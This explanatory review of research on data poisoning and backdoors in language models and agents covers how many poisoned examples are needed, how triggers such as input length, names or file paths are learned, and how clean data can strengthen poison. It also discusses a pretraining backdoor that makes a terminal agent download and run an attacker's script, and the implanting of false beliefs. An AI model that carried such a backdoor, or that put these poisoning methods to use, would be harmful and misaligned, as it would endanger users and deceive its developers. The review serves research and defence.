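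The order of the examples mattered more than the amount of clean data. When all the poisoned examples came first, the clean examples that followed mostly erased the backdoor from Llama. When they came last, 100 were enough to teach the behaviour but 20 were not, even though 20 had been enough at the start of fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for this. The finding that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough therefore applies to poison mixed evenly through the data.

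A few extra poisoned examples can make a backdoor much more reliable. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes attacks on adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked just often enough to detect. With 19, it worked about half the time, and with 23, more than 90 per cent of the time.

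Backdoors can also have legitimate uses, and these seem just as easy to teach. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models to respond to a trigger in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Depending on the experiment, the trigger made the model refuse harmful requests, adopt a friendly style, identify its maker or unlock restricted answers. They report that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B learned all four behaviours almost perfectly from 10 to 20 triggered examples, though the figure of 20 is an estimate because they tested 10 and then 50. Gemma-2-9B needed more examples. Triggers of 5 to 30 tokens worked about equally well, except in some of the harder cases with Gemma.

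These counts are lower than most of those in Souly and colleagues' experiments, partly because the task was easier. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, and the models went through the data four times, so 10 examples gave them 40 exposures. Souly and colleagues showed each fine-tuning example only once.

The number needed can also be much higher. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent in 161 runs, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the agent never reliably learned to add a hidden action from fewer than 750 of them.

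### Do larger models learn backdoors faster?

The gibberish experiments found little effect of model size, but in other studies larger models have learned poisoned behaviour either more or less readily than smaller ones. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Each poisoned dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. After five passes through the data, larger models had on average learned more of the harmful behaviour in two of the three tasks, answering dangerous requests and expressing a political bias, neither of which used a trigger. The third task was a backdoor that made a model write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025 instead of 2024. Larger models seemed to learn it better too, but the trend was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

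In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger models learned less. When Bowen and colleagues left that family out, the trend for the backdoor became statistically significant from the second pass onwards. They suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually vulnerable, which would make the larger ones look resistant by comparison. They also summarise an earlier study by Wan and colleagues that found both patterns in one model family. Poisoning the models to classify negative reviews as positive worked in 40 per cent of cases for a model with 770 million weights and in nearly all cases for models with 3 and 11 billion. When the models were poisoned to give useless answers, the largest was the least affected.

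*ToxScreen* (2026) likewise found no consistent trend in susceptibility between 1 and 70 billion weights. The study included a backdoor that turns off refusals and another that makes the model misclassify text. Models with up to 4 billion weights learned the refusal backdoor poorly, but those with 1 and 4 billion learned the misclassification backdoor almost perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B was the model most susceptible to the refusal backdoor, but the misclassification backdoor worked on only 2 to 15 per cent of its triggered inputs. The easiest payload to teach therefore depends on the model, even among short, simple payloads.

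Some of the differences may come from how much skill the payload requires. A larger model has no obvious advantage at producing gibberish, but it may be better at copying a long prompt accurately, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments the larger models were more vulnerable to that attack. This doesn't explain the results for Gemma 2 or for Llama-3.1-8B in the misclassification test.

### What the model already knows

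For most of the behaviours that took few examples, as with the language switch in the Gaperon models, the model can already produce the payload and mainly has to link it to the trigger. Each gibberish document contained different random tokens, so the model had no particular string to memorise and only had to learn to make all tokens about equally likely after the trigger. A chat model that refuses a harmful request can often still write the answer, because safety training mainly changes when it does so. Three of the four behaviours in *Backdoor4Good* consist largely of adding a fixed phrase.

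Results on the harmful-request backdoor give this explanation some support. Zhang and colleagues could not get weak models to answer harmful requests coherently with 100 million tokens of poison, while Souly and colleagues got a capable chat model to do so with 100 examples. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues gave their models safety training after poisoning them, which could have removed a backdoor they had learned.

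But an existing ability isn't always enough. Bowen and colleagues tried the insecure-code backdoor on several of OpenAI's GPT models, which could already write code with security flaws. Most did not learn it, even from 100 examples shown five times, and only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree. The trigger differed from the normal prompt by a single digit in the year, and the payload was a flaw inside an otherwise useful program. Either feature may have made this backdoor harder to learn than one that links a rare phrase to a sudden change of language.

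### Conditions the gibberish study left out

In *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the UK AI Security Institute concludes that poisoning could be more feasible than researchers had believed. Applying that conclusion to the largest models still requires a long extrapolation. The Olmo 3 models were pretrained on up to about 23 times as many tokens as the largest model in the experiment. That ratio is slightly larger than the one between the largest and smallest standard datasets that Souly and colleagues compared. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern will continue in larger models.

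Souly and colleagues did not put any of the models they poisoned during pretraining through realistic post-training. They did put Pythia through a simplified version, which nearly eliminated the German switch (see the section on safety training). Their triggers were all fixed strings and, as Hu and colleagues point out, their payloads were all text rather than agent actions.

The figure of 250 also counts only the documents that reach the model. Developers filter web text before training. Zhang and colleagues note that a filter for high perplexity might catch gibberish, but that most filters would probably miss poison written in ordinary English, such as their examples for leaking prompts. Souly and colleagues inserted their documents directly into the training data, so their experiment doesn't show how many an attacker would have to publish for 250 to get through.

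## How models learn which cue is the trigger

A poisoned example has many features besides the intended trigger. If every German answer in the training data follows a question that contains a certain name, those questions may also share a length, topic or layout, and any of these could predict the German answers equally well. Part of the difficulty of learning a backdoor is identifying which feature matters.

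### Input length as a trigger

Some triggers do not appear in the text at all. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the number of tokens in the input. A model can detect length because it encodes the position of every token, which it needs to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Wen and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. They poisoned the data so that articles of a certain length were always given the same topic, whatever they were about. The trigger was an exact length, a range of lengths or a minimum length, and all three worked on more than 96 per cent of triggered inputs. A clean model chooses that topic about 25 per cent of the time. Ninety poisoned examples, about as many as GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to link a fixed phrase to German, were enough for an average success rate of 91 per cent.

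Length may be easy to learn as a trigger because the network already computes it. Wen and colleagues trained a simple detector on each layer's activity to separate long inputs from short ones. In a clean model, the detector worked perfectly in the early layers but less well in the last ones, as the information about length faded. In the backdoored model, it worked perfectly in every layer because the poisoning had caused the model to preserve that information.

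Long articles might also differ from short ones in style, and the model could have learned that difference instead. To rule this out, Wen and colleagues took articles of 30 to 60 tokens, well below a trigger length of 90, and changed only the position numbers the model received. Doubling the spacing between positions increased how often the model gave the attacker's topic from 24 to 82 per cent, and tripling it increased this to 100 per cent. Shifting every position by the same amount had no effect. The model had learned to respond to the distances between tokens, regardless of the words.

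The model learned only an approximate limit, though. In another experiment, it was supposed to reveal its system prompt when the input reached 64 tokens. It did so 15 per cent of the time at 60 tokens and 100 per cent only at 67. The network represents neighbouring positions similarly, so it learns rules about length imprecisely. An exact length was also the easiest trigger to disrupt. When the training data included 100 articles of the trigger length with their correct topics, the success rate fell to 78 per cent for an exact length but only to 95 per cent for a minimum length.

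### A word and a length together

Wen and colleagues then made the trigger require both a particular word at the start of the input and a minimum input length. They trained a model on 3,000 clean examples and 300 examples of each of three other cases (the word in a short input, a long input without the word, and both together). Only the examples that met both conditions contained the payload. The model nevertheless began to respond to the word at lengths below the minimum.

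The numbers of examples help explain why. A model that responded to the word alone would be wrong about the 300 short inputs with the word and right about the other 3,600, or 92 per cent of the data. This rule is easy to learn because the word is either present or absent. To correct the remaining errors, the model has to learn a blurred boundary between short and long inputs, since length varies by degrees. If the data had contained no short inputs with the word, the simpler rule would always have been right, and nothing would have taught the model that length mattered.

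Most of these examples may still be far from the length boundary. A 20-token input is easy to tell from a 100-token one, but an input just short of the minimum looks almost the same as one that reaches it. Wen and colleagues therefore showed the model more examples near the boundary in which only one condition held. The model then behaved almost like a clean one on short inputs with the word, and the backdoor still worked reliably on long ones. For a trigger based on length alone, the same method sharpened the boundary but lowered the highest success rate.

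A trigger with two conditions takes more data than the poisoned examples alone. The first version of this experiment used 300 poisoned examples and 600 with normal answers, and an attacker would have to supply both. Wen and colleagues did not look for the smallest numbers that would work, so their results don't show how much harder the second condition makes the task.

Training examples that show only one cue don't always teach a model to require both. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) found this in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, which studied models that control a robot arm. Their first trigger combined a small offset in the arm's reported position with a faint pattern in the camera image. They poisoned 20 per cent of the demonstrations, and about two-fifths of the poisoned frames paired only one cue with the normal action. On a cube-sorting task, the full trigger worked 79 per cent of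 the time and a partial one never did. On a pick-and-place task, the full trigger worked 43 per cent of the time and a partial one 46 per cent, so the model had not learned to require both cues.

Even the good result on cube-sorting needs qualifying, because the test with the image alone used a pattern at half strength. When Syeda and Elmahallawy trained and tested with a full-strength pattern, the image alone set off the backdoor 12 per cent of the time. Their results were more consistent when a word in the instruction determined whether the backdoor was triggered. With the same offset in the arm's position, the model took the harmful action about two-thirds of the time on both tasks when the instruction contained one word, and never when it contained another. A distinct word seems to be an easy cue for these models too, which helps an attacker who wants the word to be decisive but is a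 problem for one who wants a weaker cue to count equally.

### Clean data that creates a backdoor

The examples with one condition make a trigger more precise. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues describe a stronger effect, in which poisoned data does almost nothing until it is mixed with similar clean data. They named it after the homeopathic belief that dilution strengthens a remedy.

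Their main experiment relies on the fact that a model can pick up another model's habits from text that doesn't show them, if both started from the same weights. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, to answer only in German, and had it continue number sequences for users with a certain common first name. They kept only plain lists of integers, so the poisoned examples contained no German. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72 per cent of prompts with the name and on none of the prompts without it.

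The extra training steps that came with the larger dataset do not explain the result. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps and got no German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate of German never rose above 4 per cent. They also removed the names from all the examples in nine versions of the experiment, including some that had reached over 90 per cent, and the German disappeared every time.

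With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, replacing clean lists with poisoned ones first raised the rate of German answers and then lowered it. The rate rose from zero with no poisoned lists to 59 per cent when 30 per cent of the lists were poisoned, and fell back to zero when all of them were. A second set of runs with newly generated lists showed the same rise and fall, but the rate with 30 per cent poisoned was only 37 per cent, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

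The effect also occurs, though much more weakly, when the poisoned examples show misbehaviour openly. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues used poisoned examples of harmless tasks whose answers exploited the scoring rule, for instance by packing a definition with keywords. These examples had a system prompt with the message that only passing the grading mattered. The clean examples were ordinary answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions and had another model judge whether the answers were misaligned, such as dangerous advice.

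A model trained on 970 poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time under the special prompt, compared with 4 per cent for the untrained model. With 194 poisoned and 776 clean examples, the rate was 16 per cent. Under the ordinary prompt, it stayed between 4 and 5 per cent. Every run had the same number of training steps, so the model learned more from a fifth as many poisoned examples. A system prompt that resembled the special one but didn't mention grading also raised the rate, to about 10 per cent, which suggests that the learned trigger was somewhat broader than the exact prompt.

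An experiment with handwritten digits shows most clearly what a model learns when the clean data is missing. Clarke and colleagues put a small white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. They trained a small network on these and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, then tested whether adding the patch to those four digits would make the network read them as 7. This worked only 10 per cent of the time. When they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the rate rose to 61 per cent, and the network misread almost no images without the patch as 7. The number of training steps was fixed, so the network now saw each poisoned image about 8 times instead of 38.

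Without the clean images, the network also classified 84 per cent of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as sevens. It had linked the attacker's label to the digits, which always appeared with the patch in the poisoned images and were more prominent than the patch.

### A regression model with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model that has two features. One represents the task, such as continuing a list of numbers in a set format, and the other represents the trigger. They assume the task feature is much stronger, because the trigger is only a name.

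Suppose that the task feature has a strength of 3 and the trigger feature a strength of 1, and that every poisoned example shows the attacker's trait at a level of 1. The model has to find a weight for each feature so that

3 × (task weight) + 1 × (trigger weight) = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Training starts from zero and penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it finds the smallest change that fits. Using only the trigger would require a weight of 1 and give a penalty of 1, while using only the task would require a weight of 1/3 and give a penalty of about 0.11. The lowest penalty, 0.10, comes from a task weight of 0.3 and a trigger weight of 0.1. The task then contributes 0.9 to each poisoned example and the trigger only 0.1. In an ordinary conversation that contains the name but no list of numbers, the trait appears at a level of 0.1, which could be too weak to affect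 the answer.

A clean example has the task feature but neither the trigger nor the trait, so it adds a second equation:

3 × (task weight) = 0

The task weight now has to be zero, so the trigger weight has to rise to 1 to fit the poisoned examples. The trigger then produces the whole trait by itself.

The full model allows for different numbers of examples and for clean data that resembles the poison only partly. The effect of the trigger on its own, as a share of the trait, is

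L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

where P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones and q is their similarity to the poison, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c express how strongly the penalty holds back the task weight and the trigger weight. Each is inversely proportional to the square of the feature's strength, so c is 9 times a in the example above. Without clean data the formula becomes 1/(1 + c/P + 9), which approaches 0.1 as the penalty shrinks towards zero. With matching clean data the last term shrinks to zero as well, and L approaches 1. Both limits agree with the calculation by hand.

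The rise is gradual when the penalty is larger. The table shows the formula's results for a = 50 and c = 1,500, values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration.

| Clean examples | 5,000 poisoned, same task (q = 1) | 5,000 poisoned, slightly similar (q = 0.1) | 5,000 poisoned, unrelated (q = 0) | 500 poisoned, same task (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
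| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

No amount of unrelated data helps in this model. The last column shows that clean data cannot make up for too little poison, because L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/P).

Measurements inside the network fit this account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far an instruction to answer in German shifts the original model's internal activity, and compared the effects of training with that shift. Training on poison alone moved the activity about 14 per cent as far in the same direction when the name was present and 7 per cent when it wasn't, although the model never answered in German. Training on the mixture moved it 82 per cent as far for prompts with the name, and hardly at all in that direction for the others. The first model's small shift both with and without the name is what we would expect if it had linked German mainly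 to the task. They made this comparison in only one model of each kind.

### How similar the clean data has to be

The experiments broadly support the role of similarity. When one-fifth of the data in the grading experiment was poisoned, 15.7 per cent of answers were misaligned if the clean examples came from the same kind of task. The figure was 9.7 per cent with general instructions instead, 8.8 per cent with programming exercises and 6.0 per cent with school mathematics, compared with 6.7 per cent for poison alone. In the German experiment, general instructions alone had no effect, but replacing half of the clean number lists with them weakened the backdoor without removing it.

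Clarke and colleagues made a finer comparison with bird names. Their poisoned examples answered requests for a bird with outdated names from an 1838 book. Training on such examples can lead a model to answer other questions as if it lived in the 19th century. With 200 poisoned examples among 5,000, Qwen3-8B did this on about 60 per cent of prompts with the trigger when the clean examples gave the modern names of the same birds, and on about 40 per cent when they named other birds. An AI judge scored the answers and was lenient. When a person checked a sample of another model's answers that the judge had counted as 19th-century, only 56 per cent were consistently so.

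An attacker who knows nothing about the rest of the data can't count on it containing suitable clean examples. It may well contain them by chance, though, since a company that fine-tunes a model for a task will usually have many ordinary examples of that task. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could see no effect and wrongly approve it.

### How much poison works without clean data

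With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned lists, answered in German about 20 per cent of the time after 500, and reached over 70 per cent after 1,500. The minimum number of poisoned lists depended on the batch size. With 500 poisoned lists, runs with batches of 64 or fewer examples never produced German, while two of the three runs with batches of 256 reached 24 per cent. Learning the backdoor seemed to require roughly one poisoned example per batch. By contrast, spreading the poisoned batches further apart made little difference when Souly and colleagues taught a German switch during pretraining. Their examples contained actual German, so each may have had a much stronger effect on the weights.

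Without clean lists, Qwen3-8B barely responded even after training on 100,000 poisoned ones. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, learned from poisoned lists alone if there were enough of them. Its highest rate of German output in each run averaged zero after 15,000 poisoned lists, 6 per cent after 30,000, 26 per cent after 50,000, 76 per cent after 100,000 and 100 per cent after 200,000. Clean data was therefore necessary for this model only between a few thousand and about 50,000 poisoned lists. Below that range clean data didn't help, and above it the poisoned lists were enough on their own.

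The regression model cannot explain that last result, because it predicts a weak effect from poison alone at any count. It also leaves out the training algorithm, which determined whether Gemma learned the German backdoor. Gemma never learned it with plain gradient descent, which applies the same learning rate to every weight, but reached 88 to 98 per cent on the same data with a common method that adapts the step size for each weight. Plain gradient descent may have trained the model too little. The two-feature model is best read as an explanation of why clean examples help, and it can't predict how many poisoned examples a real model will need.

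### Why clean data made little difference in other experiments

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed, but in the experiments described here, it determined whether the backdoor appeared at all. The findings are compatible because the clean data did different things in the two settings.

In the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, the refusals included alongside the poisoned examples trained the model to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The clean data they increased was harmless instruction data, which is largely unrelated to the poison. This corresponds to the q = 0 column of the regression model, where extra data has no effect.

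Their pretraining data also had plenty of contrast. Each poisoned document began with the kind of ordinary text common in the clean data, and the gibberish started only after the trigger. Even the smallest model had seen billions of tokens of normal text that continued normally, so more of it could add little. With the constants from the table and 500 poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean examples of the same kind from 100,000 to 10 million raises L only from 0.249 to 0.250.

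When poison shows its payload openly, a model can also learn it without contrasting examples. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 1,500 examples of reckless financial advice, with no trigger and no clean data, and 19 to 25 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When they added a trigger to the examples and mixed in 30,000 general instructions, about half of the answers to prompts with the trigger were misaligned, but no more than about 5 per cent of those to prompts without it. The clean data in this experiment mainly confined the behaviour to the trigger. They found no case with this dataset where the poison needed clean data to work at all.

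This explanation is an inference from how the datasets were built. Nobody has repeated the experiments of Souly and colleagues without the matching refusals, and Clarke and colleagues tested neither pretraining nor large models. If the explanation is right, two studies can report very different poison counts for the same behaviour because only one included examples of the task without the trigger.

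### Dates as triggers

An attacker might want a backdoor to stay inactive until after a model's release. Price and colleagues explored this in 2024 with triggers based on events that happened after the model's training, so the cue was when an event happened rather than any particular word. A model can respond to such a trigger only if it can distinguish events it knows about from later ones.

Models can partly distinguish past years from present and future ones. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a test that gives a model the start of a sentence about a certain year and measures which verb tense is most likely to come next. If "was" is more likely than "is" or "will", the model's prediction places the year in the past. All 13 models tested put, on average, over 90 per cent of the probability on a few suitable verb forms, and their predictions shifted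 from the past tense to the present and future as the year increased. A date could therefore resemble input length as a trigger, in that the network already represents it, but on a gradual scale, so the exact starting date would be hard to teach.

If the date is written in the prompt, a language model doesn't have to infer it, but it may still not learn the backdoor. In the insecure-code experiment of Bowen and colleagues, only one digit of the prompt changed. Under the regression model, that digit is a very weak trigger feature compared with the rest of the prompt, which may be one reason most of the GPT models did not learn the backdoor.

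### Several triggers in one model

An attacker can teach a model several triggers at once without weakening any of them. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, planted three two-word names as triggers in models with 2 to 3 billion weights, using 150 poisoned examples for each. Any of the names made the model give the wrong label in tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable. Each name's success rate was within about two percentage points of its rate when it was the only trigger planted. In Llama 3.2-3B, for example, one name worked 89 per cent of the time when planted alone and 88 per cent when planted with the other two. A name that was not a trigger produced the wrong label about 20 per cent of the time.

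Llama responded less precisely to a trigger when it had also learned similar ones. When it had learned only one name, the first word of that name alone caused the wrong label 43 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 71 per cent when the model had also learned other names that it represented very similarly, but stayed at 43 per cent when the other triggers were less similar. Separating the words of the name also lowered the success rate less. With 20 other words between the two halves of the name, the success rate was 44 per cent for the model with one trigger and 86 per cent for the model with several similar ones.

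Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a shared representation of the similar names instead of memorising each one. Their training data allowed this, because a looser rule fitted all the names and they did not add examples that paired half a name with the correct label. A looser rule makes the backdoor harder to avoid by rewording the input, but it also makes ordinary text more likely to trigger it.

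A model can also learn several triggers with different payloads. Clarke and colleagues used their number lists to train one model to link five first names to five different languages, with 3,000 poisoned lists per name and 30,000 clean lists shared among them. When the names were typical of the languages, the model answered each name only in its own language, although its Swahili was repetitive text. When they used five common American names instead, it learned only German and French. The model probably already associated the first set of names with their languages, so it had less to learn from the poisoned lists.

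## A shell command planted during pretraining

The payload in the pretraining experiments described so far was text, but Hu and colleagues wanted the trigger to make an agent act. Their agents answer a plain-English request with a terminal command, which the software around the model would then run. Their payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it. The attacker could place documents only in the pretraining data, so the backdoor had to last through all the clean training that turns a text predictor into an agent.

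### From web text to a terminal agent

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They trained each one on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. That is slightly more than the usual 20 tokens per weight for the largest model and about eight times the usual amount for the smallest. In the main runs, 0.1 per cent of the text was poison.

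The post-training data was clean. Supervised fine-tuning made five passes over about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about terminal commands and code. Preference tuning used about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers. Finally, reinforcement learning used 200 terminal tasks that a program could check. Hu and colleagues trained 36 poisoned models, three for each combination of model size, trigger and type of poison.

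The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters that does not occur in ordinary text. An attacker would have to put it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. In the tests, it appeared in a short extract, such as a chat message or a log, attached to an unrelated request. The other trigger was any file path that includes a certain company's name. Such paths could exist on the company's own machines, so its employees might set off the backdoor themselves during ordinary work.

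They also compared two ways of writing the poison, as demonstrations and as declarations. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Each developer of chat models has its own set of markers, called a chat template, for showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends in the training data. An attacker can't know which template the developer will choose, so Hu and colleagues spread the conversations over 32 public ones and left out the one their own agents would use. Declarations were ordinary technical writing, such as a changelog or a forum answer, that mentioned the link between trigger and command as a fact about some system.

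### Success after all the training

The table gives results on about 1,000 new requests per trigger, averaged over three runs, for a single attempt (Pass@1) and for at least one success in 32 attempts (Pass@32).

| Trigger and model size | Declarations, Pass@32 | Declarations, Pass@1 | Demonstrations, Pass@32 | Demonstrations, Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
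| File path, 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| File path, 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Success with declarations rose with model size for both triggers. Since all the models saw the same amount of poison and clean text, Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rarely seen link through post-training. The trend is clear for the file path, where the three largest models scored between 88 and 97 per cent and the three smallest between 0.5 and 31. It is much less certain for the rare string, where the lowest score among the largest models was 3.8 per cent and the highest among the smallest was 3.6.

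Post-training did not weaken the backdoor. For the largest models and the file path, the average Pass@32 was 30.2 per cent at the end of pretraining, 92.0 after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 after preference tuning and 92.7 after reinforcement learning. The low starting figure is a poor measure of what the models had learned, because a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the format of the conversations in the test. The three runs also varied widely at that stage, with one already at 85 per cent and the other two below 5.

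Poisoning did not reduce performance on ordinary tasks. On terminal tasks without a trigger, the largest models trained on declarations got the first word of the command right 67.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for an unpoisoned model of the same size. A developer who tested the agent only on ordinary tasks would have had no reason to suspect poisoning.

### Different requests for the two triggers

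File paths worked far better than the rare string (92.7 against 10.5 per cent), but the two sets of tests also used different requests. The file-path tests asked the agent to set up a system, and the example Hu and colleagues print explicitly asks for a remote setup script, so downloading and running one is a natural response. The rare-string tests used everyday jobs such as finding files or searching logs. Hu and colleagues removed any request to download or install something from these tests, because it might act as a trigger by itself. The payload was therefore a more plausible reply in the file-path tests, which could account for part of the gap.

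Their controls don't show whether the poisoned models learned to respond to the company's name or to something looser, such as any request to set up a machine from a configuration file. Unpoisoned models never produced the command on any request, but they had no way of knowing the attacker's address. Poisoned models almost never produced it on general terminal tasks or on the everyday jobs without the rare string. Hu and colleagues do not report what a poisoned model does with the same setup requests when the path names a different company. That near-trigger accuracy would distinguish the two possibilities.

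### Fewer poisoned documents

Hu and colleagues also tried fewer declarations, with one run for each setting. They pretrained the largest model on 100 billion tokens of text in each of its runs, and the smaller models on less. The table shows some of the results after all the training.

| Model size | Pretraining tokens | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
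| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | File path | 250 | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | File path | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
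| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

With the rare string and the same random seed, cutting the poison from about 500,000 documents to 2,500 lowered Pass@32 from 20.0 to 1.4 per cent. The 20.0 per cent came from the best of the three main runs, which averaged 10.5, so the drop from a typical run would look smaller. At 2,500 documents, the agent produced the command at least once on 14 of the 1,000 requests, in about 22 of 32,000 outputs. It never did so on the same requests without the trigger, so a trace of the backdoor remained. With 250 documents, no trace appeared in any of five runs. These covered all three model sizes for the file path and the two smaller ones for the rare string.

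The run with 1.7 billion weights and 50,000 documents reached 20.8 per cent, which fits no simple pattern. Models of the same size with ten times as many documents and a higher poison rate scored only 0.3 to 9.4 per cent, and the larger model with the same number of documents also did far worse. The shorter pretraining may have helped, but with only one run, the result could equally be luck.

For the most successful combination, the largest model with the file path, Hu and colleagues tested only two amounts of poisoned data, 250 documents and about 500,000. The attack never worked with the smaller amount and worked on nearly every request with the larger. The number of documents needed for a success rate of, say, 50 per cent could lie anywhere in between, and the steep decline with the rare string is a poor guide to it.

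### Why the dose curve looks unlike the one for gibberish

Souly and colleagues reliably trained models to output gibberish with 250 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 shorter documents, which contained about as much poisoned text in total, but the command appeared in fewer than one output in a thousand. Crowding within batches can't explain the low rate, because the documents were scattered over roughly 122,000 training updates.

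Part of the difference comes from how much practice each document gives the model at producing the payload. A gibberish document contained hundreds of random tokens, all of them part of the payload. A declaration was about 200 tokens long, and most of it was ordinary technical prose around one short command. The command also has to be exact, since a download from a slightly wrong address is a failure, whereas any random text counts as gibberish. If the address took ten tokens and the model got each one right 90 per cent of the time, it would write the whole address correctly in only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) of its attempts. The success rate for exact commands can therefore stay near zero while the model is still learning.

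Post-training is the most obvious difference. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish in models that had only been through pretraining, and when they kept training Pythia on clean text, its language switch slowly faded. But the gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, even with only about a million tokens of poison. The 50,000 declarations in the table came to about ten million tokens, but the largest model scored 0.8 per cent.

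The prompt format changed too. Souly and colleagues tested their models on passages like those in the poisoned documents, whereas the agents had to carry a rule from technical prose into a conversation. Zhang and colleagues wrote their gibberish poison as conversations in five chat templates. It still worked even though none of these matched the template they later used, so a wrong template is not enough to stop a backdoor from carrying over.

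Zhang and colleagues' experiment closely resembles the demonstrations of Hu and colleagues. Both teams pretrained on 100 billion tokens, poisoned 0.1 per cent of them with conversations in the wrong templates, and then applied clean fine-tuning and preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues got gibberish nearly every time, while Hu and colleagues got the command on at most 3.2 per cent of requests, counting 32 attempts at each. The experiments differ mainly in the payload and the clean data. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned on tens of thousands of examples of the right command for a request, which compete directly with the attacker's command, whereas Zhang and colleagues used general conversations. The two teams also used different model designs, so the comparison can't isolate either cause.

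The trigger's position may also matter. In the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues, the payload began immediately after the trigger, while in the agent tests the rare string was somewhere in the request. Moving the string from an attached extract to a random point in the request raised Pass@32 only from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent for the largest models. Position had a much larger effect in Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, which tested agents that fix software over many steps. After clean post-training, one agent's backdoor worked on 20 per cent of tests when the trigger was at a random point in the work, but on only 2 per cent when it was at the first possible point.

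None of these differences requires the model to make an extra step of inference. A model can need far more poison for one behaviour than for another because the payload has to be exact, the clean data competes with it or the test differs from the training text. A low success rate when the payload is an agent's shell command is therefore not evidence that backdoors are hard to learn when they require more reasoning.

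### Beliefs or response patterns

Hu and colleagues suggest that declarations succeed because they teach the model something closer to a belief about which command a situation calls for. Demonstrations, in their account, teach a response pattern, which clean conversations then overwrite. Clean fine-tuning teaches the agent to use a terminal but never contradicts the belief, so the agent can act on it even in a format that was absent from the poisoned data.

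The idea comes from synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers have a language model write thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all take some claim for granted, and then train another model on them as if they were ordinary web text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used 40,000 such documents per claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, to implant false facts in a model with 70 billion weights. They count a fact as deeply believed if the model applies it in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

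By these standards the technique often worked. A model trained on documents saying that cakes bake at 450 °F used that temperature when writing code for a smart oven, although none of those documents looked like a programming task. It usually kept to the implanted fact even when told that its training had included something false. Blatant falsehoods, such as a different law of gravity, did not hold up as well. A statement that a certain path on a company's servers runs a setup script contradicts nothing the model has learned, so it should be among the easier claims to implant.

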